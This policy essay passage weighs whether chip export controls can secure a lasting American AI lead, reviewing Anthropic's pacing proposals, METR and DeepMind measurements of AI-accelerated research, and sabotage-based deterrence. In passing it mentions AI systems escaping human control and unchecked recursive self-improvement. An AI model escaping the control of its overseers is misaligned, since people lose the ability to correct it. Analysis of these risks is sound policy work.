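Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes how a lead in computing power could grow. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. This cycle speeds up as models do more of the research. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

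The paper also claims that a government could field a new capability, such as autonomous targeting, "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for a hacking tool but much less so for targeting, which needs testing, secure networks and connections to old equipment. Anthropic says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. This view is hard to reconcile with the decisive advantage described in its 2025 submission, and fits better with a large lead that the United States would have to keep defending.

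By autumn 2026 the company was asking for a slowdown as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wanted to maintain export controls. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's second essay also backs three bills on chips and chipmaking.

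Under this plan, slowing down at home depends on slowing China. In *The Race to What?*, a critical reply to the first essay, Bauschard (2026) explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead. Rhodium Group reads the second essay in much the same way.

A rough calculation shows why the condition matters. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic account of the second essay, reports that Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one. If a company built two generations a year, the waits would total four to six months a year, most of a six-to-eight-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. But on this argument, a second purpose of chip controls is to buy time for safety work.

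Anthropic has a commercial interest in all this. It competes with Chinese developers, and chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are easier for American companies to buy. It also listed its shares on 19 November 2026, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*, and claims that a company's product will soon transform the world appeal to investors. Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the September essay can be read as marketing for the listing. But the speed limits would also bind Anthropic, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, though much of the available evidence comes from inside the company.

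### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines "leads" as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did nothing fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The estimate draws on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for making such estimates and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

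A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

Claude's help with the other tasks would raise this figure, and time spent waiting for experiments to finish would lower it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to measure how fast its models were improving. It found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. The 1.9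 figure could be too high, because the scores cover tasks that are easy to check and earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That finding doesn't rule out the compute argument, because Anthropic's training compute could have kept growing at its old rate, and running AI assistants takes chips too. A larger limitation is that METR compared Anthropic only with its own past. Nobody has published a similar study of a Chinese laboratory, so the result can't show which country gains more. Outsiders also can't check the result thoroughly because, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found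 most informative.

In its October 2026 report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind found no significant overall speed-up in AI research. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 percent faster growth was not statistically significant. AI wrote over 75 percent of production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human edits. Argon itself did better than the trend, which Google put down to more investment and computing power.

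Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited advances in recursive self-improvement for the faster pace of its models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Both accounts could be true. A real speed-up of 30 percent could easily go undetected in six months of data, and Google had released newer models since the report. But Kavukcuoglu was also promoting those models, and a measured index is better evidence than an interview. The October explanation, that more computing power produced a better model, supports part of the case for chip controls, but not the idea that the lead then reinforces itself.

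OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) shows that AI agents help much more with some research tasks than with others. The company estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those in writing code for running models. OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

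### Does the side with more chips gain more?

AI agents that do research need chips to run on. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. If 500 researchers at a laboratory each used the median amount, they would use $1.2 million worth a day. A laboratory short of chips would have to take that computing power from training, experiments or customers.

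OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. If agents are worth that much, a team that has them does as well as one with 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 times the chips and no agents. If only American laboratories had such agents, a sixfold gap in chips would be equivalent to a gap of about 8.6 times, which adds less than two months to the lag by the formula used earlier for chips. The researchers' answers are opinions about the agents of 2026, not measurements, but they suggest that the effect so far is fairly small.

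The effect could grow as agents improve. Chinese models lag by about seven months. In the seven months from March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled on the two-to-four-hour tasks, and OpenAI estimates that it rose from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

If Chinese laboratories' agents were seven months behind these, the laboratories would have both fewer chips and weaker agents to help use them, which is the compounding that Anthropic describes. However, their researchers can still do the tasks that the agents fail, and might find a way to use American agents, as the Chinese hackers did in 2025. The success rates also come from one company's own tasks and don't show how much the agents speed up its research.

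How easily the gains spread may therefore matter as much as their size. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up are unreleased, so outsiders can't query them for distillation. If companies keep their best models for their own research, the gap could be wider than comparisons of released models suggest. Methods are harder to contain than models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details might give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If a report could help others in this way, some of the speed-up must come from ideas that a rival with fewer chips could copy.

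China could also pool its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give at least one laboratory enough computing power to match the American ones. The paper predicts that this will get much harder by 2030, when training a single frontier model may take millions of chips. It also predicts that Beijing will hide its breakthroughs, so the United States might learn of them one or two years late. Washington could then wrongly believe it had a decisive lead.

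### From better models to military power

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for more than three decades, is the best-known doubter. Rhodium Group describes him and others as seeing recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and tune chips, and progress has stayed gradual enough for Chinese companies to follow. In September Huang also argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Nvidia has as plain an interest in the matter as Anthropic does. Customers based in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to late July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

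A doubling of the pace, if METR is right, is more than ordinary progress but far less than a decisive lead. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view changed several times during the study.

Even if research became very fast, the work outside the laboratory would be slower. Bauschard points out that someone has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units before a better model can help produce a fleet of drones. In the earlier missile example, a model that did all the software and analysis instantly would still leave eight years of building and testing, and a 19-month lead in AI would be over long before then. Better models might also shorten the physical work, for example by designing tests that need fewer launches, but materials and test ranges would still take time.

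China may be planning around these limits. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* described a "fast follow" strategy of accepting models one or two years behind and putting them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner than the United States does. This strategy is sensible if AI's effects arrive gradually, but it would be a serious mistake if a year's lead in models soon became a lead in everything else.

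Hacking is the main exception to the physical limits, because a new attack doesn't require a factory. The weaknesses that American companies found in widely used cryptography show how suddenly new hacking abilities can appear. A quickly gained lead in AI would therefore probably show up first in espionage and sabotage.

To gain a decisive lead over China, a country would also have to overcome China's nuclear weapons. It would need to find and destroy them, disable their launch systems or shoot down the missiles, and it could hardly test beforehand whether any of this would work. A few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Without overcoming them, a country with a large AI lead could still gain better intelligence and stronger conventional forces, which would be valuable but not decisive.

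The leading country also needs AI that follows orders. Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China. If the warning is right, the country that moves fastest might be the first to have an accident.

### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state would not only try to catch up with a rival close to dominance in AI, but also try to stop the rival's project. It would fear that the rival would either dominate it or lose control of its AI and cause a disaster. It would first use spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, strikes on data centres. Because each side can expect this,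 each has a reason not to try for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

The argument still calls for governments to track advanced chips and stop smuggling, mainly to keep powerful AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. But it suggests that a government can't safely use chips to win a decisive lead over another great power.

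The threat would deter the leader only if the rival could tell when to act, which is difficult. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. A rival might strike too late or attack a harmless site. Sabotage would also mostly delay the leader, which can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere. A missile strike on an American data centre would start a war between nuclear powers, so a threat of cyberattack is much more believable.

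Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that if China thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. China could see a growing American lead as a sign that its chance to act was running out. This is a problem for supporters of chip controls, because more effective controls would give China more reason to act early.

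A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, models a race between two players. The New Indian Express places Amodei's plan in the version where the leader would pause but the follower would use the pause to overtake it. In the model, that situation ends when the follower comes to believe a catastrophe would do it more harm than it had thought. Cutting the follower's supply of chips doesn't end it. Agreement is also less likely in the model the more each side believes that the winner takes everything. President Trump encouraged that belief in September by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

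A model this simple can't predict what Beijing will do, but Beijing's first response to the plan was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised the September essay, which had also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That could help after an accident, but neither government would learn from it how fast the other's models are improving.
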